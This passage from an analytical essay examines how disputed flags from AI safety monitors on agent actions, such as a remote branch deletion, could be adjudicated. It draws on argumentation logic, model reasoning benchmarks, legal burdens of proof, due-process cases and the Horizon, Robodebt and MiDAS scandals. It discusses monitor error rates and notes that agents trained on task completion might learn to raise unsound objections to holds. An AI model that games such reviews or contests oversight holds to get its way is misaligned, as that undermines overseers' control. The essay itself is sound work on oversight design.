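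Undercutting attacks succeed regardless of preferences. Modgil and Prakken reason that an undercutter is itself a reason not to draw the inference, so ranking the inference above the undercutter would contradict it. In the branch case, C undercuts the step from a vague request to permission for the remote deletion, so it succeeds even if the company ranks users' requests very highly. Likewise, if a monitor tends to misread branch names, the company can't protect the monitor's flags by ranking them above all objections. The company would have to answer the undercutter, for example by showing that the monitor read these names correctly.

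They treat some attacks on premises in the same way. If an argument assumes something only because no evidence contradicts it, contrary evidence defeats the argument regardless of the ranking. For example, a monitor may flag the deletion on the assumption that the user never named the remote branches in a message. A genuine message naming them defeats this assumption, however reliable the monitor usually is.

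Ranking rules isn't enough to rank arguments, because an argument can combine strong and weak steps. Suppose the user's request weakly supports "the user meant the remote branches too", and a strong rule leads from there to "the deletion is authorised". The flag's argument has one step of medium strength. The last-link principle compares the final defeasible steps, so the argument for authorisation wins. The weakest-link principle compares the weakest parts, so the flag wins. Weakest-link seems better suited to this case, because the dispute is about what the user meant, and a strong rule about authority doesn't settle that.

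A company could base its ranking on how specific a request is, who has authority over the branches, or the monitors' measured error rates. Modgil and Prakken note that in some frameworks the preferences are conclusions of arguments, so a user could also dispute the ranking. Other researchers give arguments numerical weights or require them to meet a standard of proof. With any of these methods, someone still has to decide what happens to the command when the arguments tie.

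### Facts and rules that may be wrong

Valid reasoning from false facts can still give the wrong result. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a simulated robot arm pushed a cube across a three-by-three grid. Rules in defeasible logic determined when the cube could enter the centre cell, and the planner rejected pushes that it predicted would break these rules. The cube stayed out of forbidden cells in 64.7% of runs, 5.9 times as often as without the rules.

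Many of the remaining violations happened because the planner's model predicted that the cube would stop in a permitted cell when the push actually moved it into the forbidden one. When the researchers added a safety margin for uncertainty about the cube's position, compliance rose to 88.7%. A monitor that misreads the target of a deletion would likewise apply sound rules to a false fact.

The experiment also showed that a rule can have several faithful readings. "Stay out of the centre cell" could apply to the middle of the cube or to its whole footprint, and it could apply at separate moments or throughout the movement. Compliance differed drastically depending on the reading. The rule that a user must name the target of a deletion has the same problem. "Delete everything starting with old- from the server" may or may not name each branch, and someone must define *named* before the question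 can be settled with the logic.

People and models can also make errors when they write the rules. In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (2025), Horner, Mateis and colleagues had language models translate parts of an Australian telecommunications code into defeasible rules. Common mistakes included missing, unnecessary or wrong premises. One incomplete example lists four conditions under which a company may close a customer's complaint, but omits the rule that it otherwise may not. A pipeline with a similar gap in its rules would have exceptions to a prohibition that nobody had written down.

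The rule "flagged ⇒ ¬authorised" needs a justification too. Pollock allows a defeasible inference from a general pattern to a particular case when the probability is high. But where dangerous actions are rare, most flags may be wrong. Reinstatement doesn't improve those odds, because an argument can survive every objection raised and still probably be wrong. A company can nevertheless adopt the rule as a policy that flagged commands need permission.

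### How well language models reason defeasibly

Many pipelines would leave this reasoning to a language model. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 1,440 problems that use the ASPIC+ framework. The problems cover twelve tasks, such as working out which claims survive, predicting how a change affects them, and adding arguments to produce a required result. Software computes the correct answers or checks the models' answers, so the scores don't depend on human or AI graders.

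The best model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved 82.4% of the problems completely, but only 57.5% of those that asked where the support for a rejected claim failed and which attacks were responsible. Its partial-credit score on that task was 93.6 out of 100, so it usually got most of the answer right. But for a disputed flag, one missed attack can reverse the result. The benchmark didn't include Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models, so other current models may do better.

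In the claim-labelling task, errors were associated with long derivations and undecided claims. Contested flags often produce undecided claims, and a model that labels one "in" or "out" anyway would create a finding that the arguments don't support. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 92.9% of problems under the last-link principle and 71.8% under weakest-link, but the two sets contained different problems, so the principle may not explain the whole gap.

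When Deveci and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with the benchmark's automatic checks as the reward, it improved much more at constructing arguments than at analysing them. On new problems, its success rate at changing a set of arguments to reach a required result rose from 24.4% to 80.0%. On the analytical tasks, it rose only from 16.4% to 26.6%. A company that trains an agent this way could therefore make it better at attacking a flag without making it much better at judging whether the attack succeeds.

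The training also didn't make the model more likely to revise its conclusions. On Belief-R, a benchmark in which new evidence sometimes requires a model to withdraw an earlier conclusion, the model almost never withdrew one before or after the training. Yet on BoardgameQA, where the problem specifies which source to prefer when two conflict, it scored above 92% even before the training. A monitor may therefore handle a new message from the user better if the monitor's instructions specify what that message overrides.

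A pipeline can avoid some of these errors by having a language model list the arguments and attacks and ordinary software compute which arguments survive. Deveci and colleagues checked their software against a separately written program on 11,400 sets of arguments, and the two agreed on the status of every claim. The language model could still overlook an argument or invent an attack, but a reviewer can check a short list of arguments against the transcript more easily than a long explanation of why the flag should stand.

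## Who has to prove what when an accusation is disputed in law?

A court, unlike a formal argumentation system, has to reach a judgment even when the evidence is evenly balanced. The law therefore has rules about who must bring evidence, how convincing it must be and who loses if doubt remains. American courts have also decided what officials may do to someone before a full hearing, in cases about suspending licences and benefits. These suspensions resemble a hold on an agent's action.

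### The burdens of production and persuasion

"Burden of proof" can mean the burden of production or the burden of persuasion. The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence to make an issue worth considering. A party that doesn't meet this duty can lose the issue before anyone weighs the evidence. The burden of persuasion is the risk of losing if the judge or jury remains unconvinced at the end. According to *Michigan Rule of Evidence 301, I Presume*, the law generally places this risk on the party that alleges the fact.

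The burden of producing evidence and the burden of persuasion can fall on different parties for the same issue. *Presumptions in Legal Argumentation* (Macagno and Walton, 2012) describes a murder trial in which the defendant claims self-defence. The defendant has to produce some evidence for this, which can be fairly weak. The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the killing was not self-defence.

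Lawyers often say at this point that the burden of proof has shifted. Macagno and Walton follow Prakken and Sartor, who argue that the burden of production never shifts. Once the defendant has met it, it plays no further part in the trial. Instead, a "tactical" burden shifts to whichever side would probably lose if nobody offered more evidence. In an example that Walton (2008) discusses in *Presumption, Burden of Proof and Lack of Evidence*, a witness testifies that the victim attacked the defendant with a knife, so the prosecution needs an answer. It finds another witness who says that the defendant had time to run away, and the defendant then needs an answer to that.

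Lawmakers can also assign the burdens differently. In a contract dispute, the party seeking to enforce the contract must prove that the other side accepted an offer, but a party who claims to have been deceived must prove the deception. The encyclopedia article *Burden of Proof* explains that even in criminal cases, American states have made defendants prove issues such as insanity, duress or self-defence.

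In the branch case, the user's message, "clean up old branches", is enough to meet a burden of production, so a reviewer has to consider the agent's reply that the user asked for the deletion. If the reviewer then can't decide whether the message covered remote branches, the outcome depends on where the company has placed the burden of persuasion. The command runs if the burden is on whoever wants to block it, and stays blocked if the burden is on whoever wants to run it. If the company hasn't assigned the burden, the outcome depends on the software's default.

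### How convincing the evidence must be

A standard of proof determines how much doubt is too much. The main American standards, from weakest to strongest, permit increasingly serious actions:

| Standard | What it requires | Example of what it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts that point to possible wrongdoing | A brief stop by the police |
| Probable cause | Reasonable grounds for belief, which may fall short of "more likely than not" | An arrest, or the suspension of a licence until a prompt hearing |
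| Preponderance of the evidence | More likely than not | An award of damages in an ordinary civil case |
| Clear and convincing evidence | A high probability | Indefinite commitment to a mental hospital |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Near certainty | A criminal conviction |

Officials usually apply reasonable suspicion and probable cause quickly, often after hearing only one side, and the actions they take are provisional. A court applies the three stronger standards after both sides have had a chance to present evidence, and its decision is meant to last. An arrest on probable cause therefore doesn't establish, even weakly, that the suspect is guilty. A hold differs from a recorded violation in the same way that an arrest differs from a court's decision.

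*Addington v. Texas* (1979) concerned the choice between the stronger standards. Frank Addington's mother asked a Texas court to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely. He admitted he was mentally ill but denied he was dangerous. One Texas court held that the state had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, but a higher one held that a preponderance of the evidence was enough. The U.S. Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence.

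The Court reasoned that a standard of proof allocates the risk of error between the parties. Under a preponderance standard they share it about equally, which is acceptable when two private parties are arguing over money. In a criminal trial, society bears almost all of the risk, accepting that some guilty people will go free. Addington stood to lose far more from a mistaken commitment than the state would from a mistaken release, so he should not have to bear half the risk.

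The standard of proof affects who bears the errors, even when the evidence is the same. Suppose a company reviews 100 flagged deletions, and the evidence gives each a 60% chance of being unauthorised. If the company records a violation whenever one is more likely than not, it will record 100 violations, about 40 of them wrongly. If it requires a probability of 75%, it will record none and miss about 60.

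The Court rejected proof beyond reasonable doubt partly because a mistaken commitment can be corrected later, since doctors and relatives keep observing the patient. Releasing someone who badly needs treatment also harms that person. And whether somebody is dangerous depends on psychiatrists' interpretation, so the state might never be able to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. States may set a higher standard than the Court requires, and *Clear but Unconvincing* (2021), an article on the case, notes that some courts have required proof beyond reasonable doubt for commitment.

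The standard of proof can be higher when the loss is permanent. In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a preponderance of the evidence is too weak a basis for ending a parent's rights, because the loss is permanent and the risk of error is high. In *In re Winship* (1970), the Court reasoned that it would be unfair to imprison people for years on evidence only strong enough to win a civil case.

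Nobody knows how much the wording of a standard of proof changes verdicts. The Court conceded in *Addington* that there were no directly relevant studies, and suspected that jurors find "clear and convincing evidence" harder to grasp than the standards above and below it. A company that tells its reviewers to require "clear and convincing evidence" of a violation would have to check whether the instruction changes their decisions.

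### Standards that take behaviour into account

Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, objects that courts set these standards without asking how they will affect people's future behavior. A lower standard deters more harmful acts because offenders are more likely to face a penalty. It also discourages, or "chills", some harmless acts because innocent people are more likely to face one too.

In Kaplow's view, the best standard of proof therefore depends on how many harmful and useful acts a change in the standard would prevent, and on how much harm or good those acts do. It doesn't depend directly on whether the defendant is more likely than not to be guilty. If the harm is great and easy to deter, and little useful activity is at risk, weak evidence should be enough. Very strong evidence is needed when the harm is small and mostly impossible to deter, and the penalty would scare many people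 away from useful activity.

High stakes don't settle the matter either. Kaplow points out that they often make wrongful acquittals worse as well as wrongful convictions, and if both harms double, their relative weight stays the same.

Requiring stronger evidence can increase the number of wrongful findings. Suppose a company bars employees from using agents if it finds that they approved something reckless. Under a lax standard, 100 employees use agents for legitimate but sensitive work, and the company wrongly penalises 10% of them. Under a stricter standard, it wrongly penalises only 5%, but 300 employees are willing to do such work, so wrongful penalties rise from 10 to 15. The stricter standard may still be better, since 200 more people are doing useful work. Kaplow concludes that minimising the number of wrongful findings is a poor goal in itself.

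Some decisions are mainly about future conduct, such as whether to license a driver, approve a drug or allow a merger. Kaplow analyses these differently because the prohibition itself prevents the harm, whether or not anyone is deterred. Blocking an agent's command belongs in this group. Lowering the evidence threshold slightly is worthwhile if:

N_H × h × G > N_B × b × V

N_H and N_B are the numbers of harmful and benign acts that come up for a decision, and h and b are the shares of each whose evidence lies right at the threshold. G is the average net gain from prohibiting a harmful act (the harm avoided minus any benefit lost), and V is the average benefit lost by prohibiting a benign one. The threshold is best when the two sides are equal.

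The preponderance rule leaves out G and V and compares only N_H × h with N_B × b. It would therefore allow any deletion that is probably harmless, even when a needless hold does far less harm than a wrongful deletion, as in the earlier calculation.

Kaplow admits that the quantities in such calculations are hard to determine. The model for future conduct also assumes that a prohibition works perfectly and costs nothing to enforce. Many measures both prevent future harm and influence how people behave. Revoking a licence keeps a dangerous driver off the road, but it also punishes past driving, so other drivers may change their behaviour. A company blocks a command mainly to stop it from running, but users may learn to write clearer requests or to switch the monitor off.

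### Presumptions

A presumption allows a court to accept one fact once somebody has proved another. In an example from Macagno and Walton, a man seeking compensation for damage to a bicycle has to prove that he owned it. Under Dutch law, he can do this by proving that he possessed it, unless there is evidence that it belonged to someone else. Walton reports that Ullmann-Margalit sees presumptions as practical guides for when information is missing or conflicting. In her account, the inference establishes only that "a certain fact is presumed", not the fact itself. A pipeline could likewise treat a flagged deletion as unauthorised without recording this as an established fact.

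Contrary evidence can displace a rebuttable presumption, such as the bicycle one, but not a conclusive presumption. According to commentary from the North Dakota Courts, conclusive presumptions are therefore rules of substantive law. If the law conclusively presumes that a trainer is responsible whenever a horse tests positive for drugs, the trainer's actual fault no longer matters and the offence is having a drugged horse. An Illinois court rejected such a rule as unconstitutional in 1969, but a federal appeals court upheld West Virginia's in 1975. Similarly, if a monitor's flag conclusively bars an agent's action, the rule "don't send secrets outside" becomes "don't do anything that the monitor classifies as sending secrets outside".

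Lawyers also disagree about how much evidence it takes to displace a rebuttable presumption. The view associated with the legal scholar James Bradley Thayer is that a presumption imposes only a burden of production. Once the other side offers enough evidence to rebut it, the presumption disappears and the court decides the question on the evidence. Edmund Morgan held that the presumption also shifts the burden of persuasion, so the other side has to convince the court that the presumed fact is false.

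Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, *Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, requires the party opposing a presumption to produce evidence but leaves the burden of persuasion where it was. The law firm Phillips, Hunt & Walker, in *Fed. R. Evid. 301*, calls this the bursting-bubble approach. Harvard Wiki's *Conflicting Presumptions* describes the rule as an adaptation of that approach whose exact effect remains somewhat unclear. States can choose different rules. North Dakota follows Morgan's approach, while Rule 301 of the Indiana Rules of Evidence (2014) leaves the burden of persuasion in place but gives the presumption "continuing effect" after contrary evidence is introduced.

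Suppose a flag creates a presumption that the deletion is unauthorised, and that without this presumption, whoever wants to block the deletion would bear the burden of persuasion. If nobody replies, the deletion stays blocked under both Thayer's view and Morgan's. If the user's message leaves a reviewer evenly divided, the deletion goes ahead under Thayer's view but stays blocked under Morgan's. Under a preponderance standard, the final burden of persuasion affects the outcome only when the reviewer is evenly divided.

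Under a stricter standard of proof, Thayer's and Morgan's views lead to different outcomes in more cases. If the standard is a probability of 75%, Thayer's view allows the deletion unless the evidence shows at least a 75% chance that it is unauthorised, while Morgan's view blocks it unless the evidence shows at least a 75% chance that it is authorised. The outcomes are opposite whenever the chance that it is authorised is between 25% and 75%, so the choice between the two views can matter more than the choice of monitor.

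A presumption of Thayer's kind gives little protection if any reply from the agent can end it. The company has to specify what counts as evidence. For example, it could accept a message from the user but not the agent's description of one. Morgan's version is weak when few flags are right. If only 17% are, as in the earlier example of Anthropic's full pipeline, the user could cite that figure to argue that the deletion is probably fine. A presumption meant to survive such low odds also has to specify which evidence can rebut it, or it would fail in nearly every case where dangerous actions are rare.

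### Suspensions before a hearing

The US Constitution forbids the government to deprive people of life, liberty or property without due process of law. This usually entitles them to a hearing, but not always to one before the government acts. George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency reviewed a questionnaire he had filled in and reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant. It told him it had tentatively found him no longer disabled. He disagreed in writing, but the payments stopped. He sued, arguing that the government should have given him a hearing first.

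In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court set out three factors for deciding what procedure the government owes someone:

1. the private interest that the official action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

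Eldridge lost by six votes to two. The case text published by FindLaw shows how the factors worked against him. He would receive all the missed payments if he won at a later hearing. Disabled workers were also less likely to be destitute than welfare recipients, who were entitled to a hearing before their payments stopped. The agency based its decisions mainly on medical reports, which are easier to assess on paper than a witness's honesty. Before stopping payments, it also gave recipients its reasons, a summary of the evidence and access to the file, so they could answer the specific point against them.

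*Barry v. Barchi* (1979) is closer to a disputed flag because it began with an automatic inference from a test. A horse finished second in a harness race in New York on 22 June 1976, and a urine test then showed that it had been drugged. The state's rules presumed, subject to rebuttal, that its trainer, John Barchi, had either drugged it or carelessly failed to protect it. Barchi said he was innocent, and two lie-detector tests supported his claim that he had known nothing about the drugging. On 8 July, the racing authorities suspended his licence for 15 days, starting on 10 July.

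The U.S. Supreme Court held that the state could suspend Barchi first and hold the full hearing later. The state needed only probable cause to suspend him, and its testing official's word was enough even though nobody had yet challenged it. The presumption then gave the state probable cause to believe that Barchi was at least negligent. He had also had 16 days' notice and several chances to give investigators his side.

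New York nevertheless lost because its law did not guarantee a prompt hearing after the suspension began. The law set no deadline for the hearing and gave officials up to 30 days afterwards to issue a decision, so a trainer could easily serve the full 15-day suspension before the state had to prove anything. The Court saw little or no public interest in delay once the suspension had started, and all nine justices agreed that this part of the law was unconstitutional. Justice Brennan, writing for four of them, added that even a short suspension could do a trainer permanent damage, because owners move their horses to other trainers and may never come back.

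In *Mackey v. Montrym*, decided the same year, the hearing was available almost immediately. After a collision in Massachusetts, police arrested Donald Montrym for drunk driving and asked him to take a breath test. He refused, changed his mind about 20 minutes later, and was told it was too late. State law required a 90-day suspension for refusing. But a driver could walk into a registry office on the day he gave up his licence and ask for a hearing. The state said a decision would follow in a day or two, while Montrym thought it could take 7 to 10 days.

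The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law five to four. The majority considered the officer's report reliable because the officer had seen the refusal, another person had witnessed it, and lying in the report was a crime. The majority also worried that if drivers could keep their licences until a hearing, more of them would refuse the test and demand a hearing to gain time, which would sharply increase the number of hearings.

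Justice Stewart's dissent disputed both the reliability of the officer's account and the urgency of the suspension. Montrym said nobody had warned him about the suspension, and the officer said the opposite. The dissenters saw no reason to assume that the police version of such an encounter was always accurate. They also argued that the suspension punished drivers for refusing to cooperate and was not an emergency measure to remove dangerous drivers. A later hearing could shorten the suspension but couldn't give back the days already lost.

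Whether a hearing is prompt enough depends on the length of the suspension. A decision after ten days would still have spared Montrym most of his 90-day suspension, but it would have done little for Barchi. Even at a prompt hearing, the accused may bear the burden of persuasion. In Massachusetts, the driver had to show, for example, that he had not refused the test.

Courts can also lift a suspension while they consider whether it was lawful. *NyRA vs Baffert ruling* (2021) records that a federal court stopped the operator of three New York racetracks from enforcing its suspension of the trainer Bob Baffert until his lawsuit was resolved. A pipeline can likewise reinstate a suspended agent while it reviews a disputed flag, but if it lifts a hold on an irreversible command, the command can run before the review is finished and cannot be undone.

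### What carries over to a flagged agent

Due process restrains governments and protects people. Barchi could invoke it because New York law entitled him to keep his licence unless he was at fault. A company can withdraw its agent's permissions for any reason, and blocking one command may delay a user by only a few minutes. The legal rules therefore don't apply to the agent, but some of the reasons behind them don't depend on anyone having rights.

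The harm that errors cause is one such reason, though it can lead to different results. The Court allowed suspensions in *Barchi* and *Mackey* partly because it trusted the initial evidence. It judged the risk of a false police report "insubstantial" without citing an error rate. A flag with a 17% chance of being right is not comparable to an eyewitness's sworn report, so these cases don't support treating it as reliable. Such a flag can justify a short hold only because the hold does little harm.

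The timing also differs, because the state can let a driver keep driving until a hearing and still suspend the licence afterwards, but an agent allowed to act until someone reviews the flag will have deleted the branches before the review starts. The dispute over prior hearings therefore matters little for holding a single irreversible command. It matters more for broader measures, such as pausing a session or withdrawing an agent from use, where a reviewer may have time to hear the case first.

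Suspensions and refusals both need prompt review. If a mistaken refusal lasts for a whole unattended run of Claude Code, the user discovers it too late to save the run, just as Barchi could have served his whole suspension before a review cleared him. A company can avoid this by setting a review deadline that is short compared with the task, or by limiting how long the refusal lasts.

Access to evidence also matters, whoever the accused is. New York could reasonably presume negligence because trainers had a duty to guard their horses and were well placed to explain what they had done. In the branch case, it likewise makes sense to ask the user for evidence of what the request meant. But only the company that runs the monitor can find out what the monitor received and how often it errs. Unlike Eldridge, a user who sees only "Blocked by classifier" can't respond to the specific objection. If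 the company wants users to carry the burden of rebutting a flag, it should tell them what the flag was based on.

The argument about incentives from *Mackey* may be stronger for agents. If any objection lifted a hold until a reviewer had considered the objection, training that rewards finished tasks would also reward objections, even unsound ones. Keeping the hold during the review removes that advantage. Deterrence works less directly for agents than in Kaplow's model. Users can respond to penalties and delays themselves, but a penalty affects an agent's later behaviour only if the company uses the finding in training, in the agent's instructions or in choosing which agent to deploy. If the finding is false, those changes may make the agent too timid.

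Other reasons for the doctrine don't apply to AI agents. Stewart argued that hearings serve "basic fairness" as well as accuracy, and high standards of proof are justified partly because a conviction or commitment takes away a person's freedom and reputation. Kaplow notes that strict standards also make it harder for a government to abuse its power against political opponents. None of these is a reason for a company to require proof beyond reasonable doubt before it records that an agent exceeded its authority, although the harm from acting on a false record may still justify a demanding standard.

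These reasons apply again when a company uses the flag against a person. An employee whose agent deleted a colleague's branches could lose their job. Constitutional due process may not bind a private employer, but the employee has a livelihood and a reputation at stake, as Barchi did. Although the flag was enough to stop the command, the company should need more evidence to blame the employee. It should also show the employee the evidence and let them answer it before deciding.

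## How has the law treated disputed findings made by machines?

Public bodies in Britain, Australia and the United States have accused hundreds of thousands of people of theft, fraud or owing money because a computer reported a discrepancy. Three well-documented examples are the Post Office's Horizon prosecutions, Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's MiDAS system. In each case, judges or official inquiries later worked out who had to prove what, and what evidence the accused could get.

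### Horizon

Horizon is the accounting software that Fujitsu supplied for Post Office branches. When it showed a cash shortfall, the Post Office told the subpostmaster who ran the branch to cover it, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the 11 years before, a rise from about 8 a year to more than 50. Either better detection or false alarms could have caused this rise, and the Post Office kept prosecuting without finding out which.

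English law had recently made this kind of evidence easier to use. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone relying on a computer document had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. On the Law Commission's advice, Parliament repealed the section, and since 2000 courts have presumed that computers work correctly. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), this presumption is rebuttable, so if someone shows that the software may not have been working, whoever relies on the evidence has to prove that it was.

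Subpostmasters needed evidence to show that the computer system "may not have been working". Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, and its engineers could alter branch accounts remotely. The subpostmasters did not have the log, and Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points out that they also lacked the IT and accountancy skills to find the faults themselves. Lee Castleton represented himself in a civil case over a shortfall of about £26,000. He lost in 2007, and legal costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him.

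In criminal cases, the Post Office had to prove theft beyond reasonable doubt and disclose material that might help the defence. The Court of Appeal found in *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021) that the Post Office had withheld evidence of Horizon's faults, treated a shortfall in the accounts as an indisputable loss, and left the accused to prove that no money was missing.

It is unclear how much the presumption itself contributed. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* concedes that, as far as its author knows, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case. Perhaps nobody needed to, because the courts already assumed the computer was right. In that case, abolishing the presumption would achieve little unless defendants also got access to the system's records.

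Computer Weekly reports that the faults came to light when 555 former subpostmasters sued the Post Office together. Their High Court case showed that Horizon errors had caused phantom losses. Lord Beamish said in the *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (Parallel Parliament, 2026) that the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money on its defence. Parliament quashed most of the convictions as a group in May 2024 without re-examining each case, so nobody has established exactly how many of the shortfalls were phantom.

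### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme to find overpaid welfare recipients. The software compared the income people had reported each fortnight with annual figures from the tax office. If the two differed and the person didn't explain why, the software could spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculate a debt from that.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost their job and then claimed benefits, correctly reporting no income. Averaging their earnings over the year assigns them A$1,000 for every fortnight, so they seem to have hidden A$1,000 each time they claimed. An annual total can't show when someone earned the money. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, make the general point that if two explanations fit the observations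 equally well, neither those observations nor more of the same kind can show which is true.

The royal commission on the scheme reported in 2023 that people in effect had to disprove their debts. To do so, they often needed payslips that were several years old, from employers who might have closed. The government could legally demand pay records from employers and had done so in earlier compliance work, but under the new scheme it left the people accused of owing money to get the records themselves.

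In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. Some of these people may have owed money, but averaging could not show who or how much.

The government had reason to doubt the method from the start, because its own lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging would be unlawful without a change in legislation. In 2017, a tribunal member ruled in several cases that averaging did not prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, the decisions stayed unpublished, and the scheme kept using averaging for everyone else. The government conceded the point only in November 2019, in a test case that Deanna Amato brought in the Federal Court.

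### MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud in benefit claims. It too could spread earnings evenly over a period, in this case a quarter, and people could then be accused of hiding income in weeks when they had not worked.

MiDAS sent each suspect a multiple-choice questionnaire that included a question about whether they had intentionally given false information, but didn't explain why the system had flagged them. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended. If someone didn't reply within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud by default. They then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and the agency could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

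The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the system had made automatically and reversed about 93% of them, so the software alone was right about 7% of the time. Where staff had played some part in the decision, about 44% of the findings were wrong. The 7% is lower than the 17% calculated earlier for a flag from Anthropic's full pipeline, which was already too low for a finding of misconduct.

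A federal lawsuit in 2015 challenged the system that Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used to detect fraud, and the agency stopped making automatic fraud findings that year. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Michigan's Supreme Court allowed people to sue the state for damages on the claim that it had violated their right to due process when it took their money.

### Who could have tested the machine?

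In all three schemes, the accuser was in the best position to test the machine's finding and could win without doing so. The Post Office could have asked Fujitsu for its error records, Australian officials could have asked employers for pay records, and Michigan's agency could have had someone read the file. Computer Weekly describes this imbalance in Horizon, where the party without access had to say how the computer was unreliable, but the party with access did not have to reveal possible faults. Criminal prosecutors did have a duty to disclose, but this didn't help defendants who had no way of knowing what the Post Office was withholding.

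A high standard of proof was not enough to protect the subpostmasters. Juries had to be sure that the defendant was dishonest, but the evidence that money was missing came from Horizon, and courts scrutinized it much less. A reviewer of a flagged deletion could make the same mistake by demanding strong evidence that the agent ignored its instructions, while accepting without checking the monitor's report that the agent deleted something.

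Under Robodebt and MiDAS, silence also counted against the accused. If someone never saw the letter, or paid because arguing was too much trouble, the finding stood, and officials could mistake the lack of complaints for evidence of accuracy. People who won disputes had their own debts cancelled, but the method stayed the same. A company that lets users clear mistaken flags one at a time can similarly resolve hundreds of complaints without fixing the monitor.

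### The English presumption under review

In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether the presumption was still suitable. It suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of fraud-detection software, and excluding material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. Under that division, a log of an agent running a deletion command would be recorded material, while a monitor's flag on the command would be generated evidence. In September 2026, the ministry still promised on its web page to provide a summary of the responses "in due course".

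In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment that would have abolished the presumption and allowed courts to admit disputed computer evidence only if they were reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. According to Parallel Parliament, she withdrew the amendment after talks with the minister, who apparently preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules. Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, accepted that this might be right but complained that it left the presumption in place. Baroness Kidron asked how someone accused because of a glitch could argue their case without proper access to the system.

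The main argument against reform is the volume of computer evidence. According to Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, the government had earlier objected that almost all criminal cases rely on such evidence to some extent, so changing the burden of proof could impede prosecutors. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) likewise warn of "potentially severe consequences" if someone had to establish in every case that a computer had worked correctly.

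But Chakrabarti's amendment would not have required that, since it let in unchallenged evidence without such proof. Other countries also seem to manage with stricter rules. Arbuthnot cited a letter in which the minister said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication.

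At the same meeting in May, the committee approved draft rules on evidence from computer systems for ministers to discuss with the peers. The draft was meant to promote compliance with two sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. One of them requires proof that information a person entered into a machine was accurate, but does not affect the presumption that the machine was properly set. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which came into force on 5 October, did not change the rules' hearsay provisions. The presumption therefore survives, and a defendant who challenges a computer's finding must still first give grounds for doubting it.

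### Proposed Rule 707 and the EU's Product Liability Directive

In the United States, a proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would put the initial burden on the party that relies on the machine. Under existing Rule 702, a party may present an expert's opinion only if it shows that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Rule 707 would apply the same test to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, except the output of simple scientific instruments.

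The federal judiciary published the proposal for comment in August 2025, and under the usual timetable it could not take effect before December 2027. It would also govern only what evidence federal courts admit. A state agency like Michigan's or an employer could still accuse people based on untested software.

The European Union has moved the burden further, but only for some kinds of harm. The European Commission withdrew its planned AI Liability Directive in February 2025, leaving a revised Product Liability Directive that member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026 (Bauer, 2026, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*). The revised directive covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products that come onto the market after that date.

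An injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but once they have presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, as long as the order is proportionate and protects trade secrets. If the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

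Another presumption covers cases that remain excessively difficult to prove because of their technical complexity, even after the maker has disclosed evidence. The claimant then has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The maker can rebut all of these presumptions. These rules correct the imbalance in the Horizon cases, because a party that withholds its error records weakens its own case.

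The directive wouldn't have helped the subpostmasters, though. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses or a false accusation, so an employee whom a monitor wrongly accused couldn't claim under it. A company whose agent deleted its remote branches couldn't claim either, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes.

### How challengers fail to get evidence

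*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examined lawsuits over AI and other automated systems and found that many ended before trial because the challenger couldn't get the necessary evidence. It describes a "Catch-22" in which challengers have to justify their request for access but can't do so without the information they are requesting. Companies can also refuse access on grounds such as trade secrecy, users' privacy or cost.

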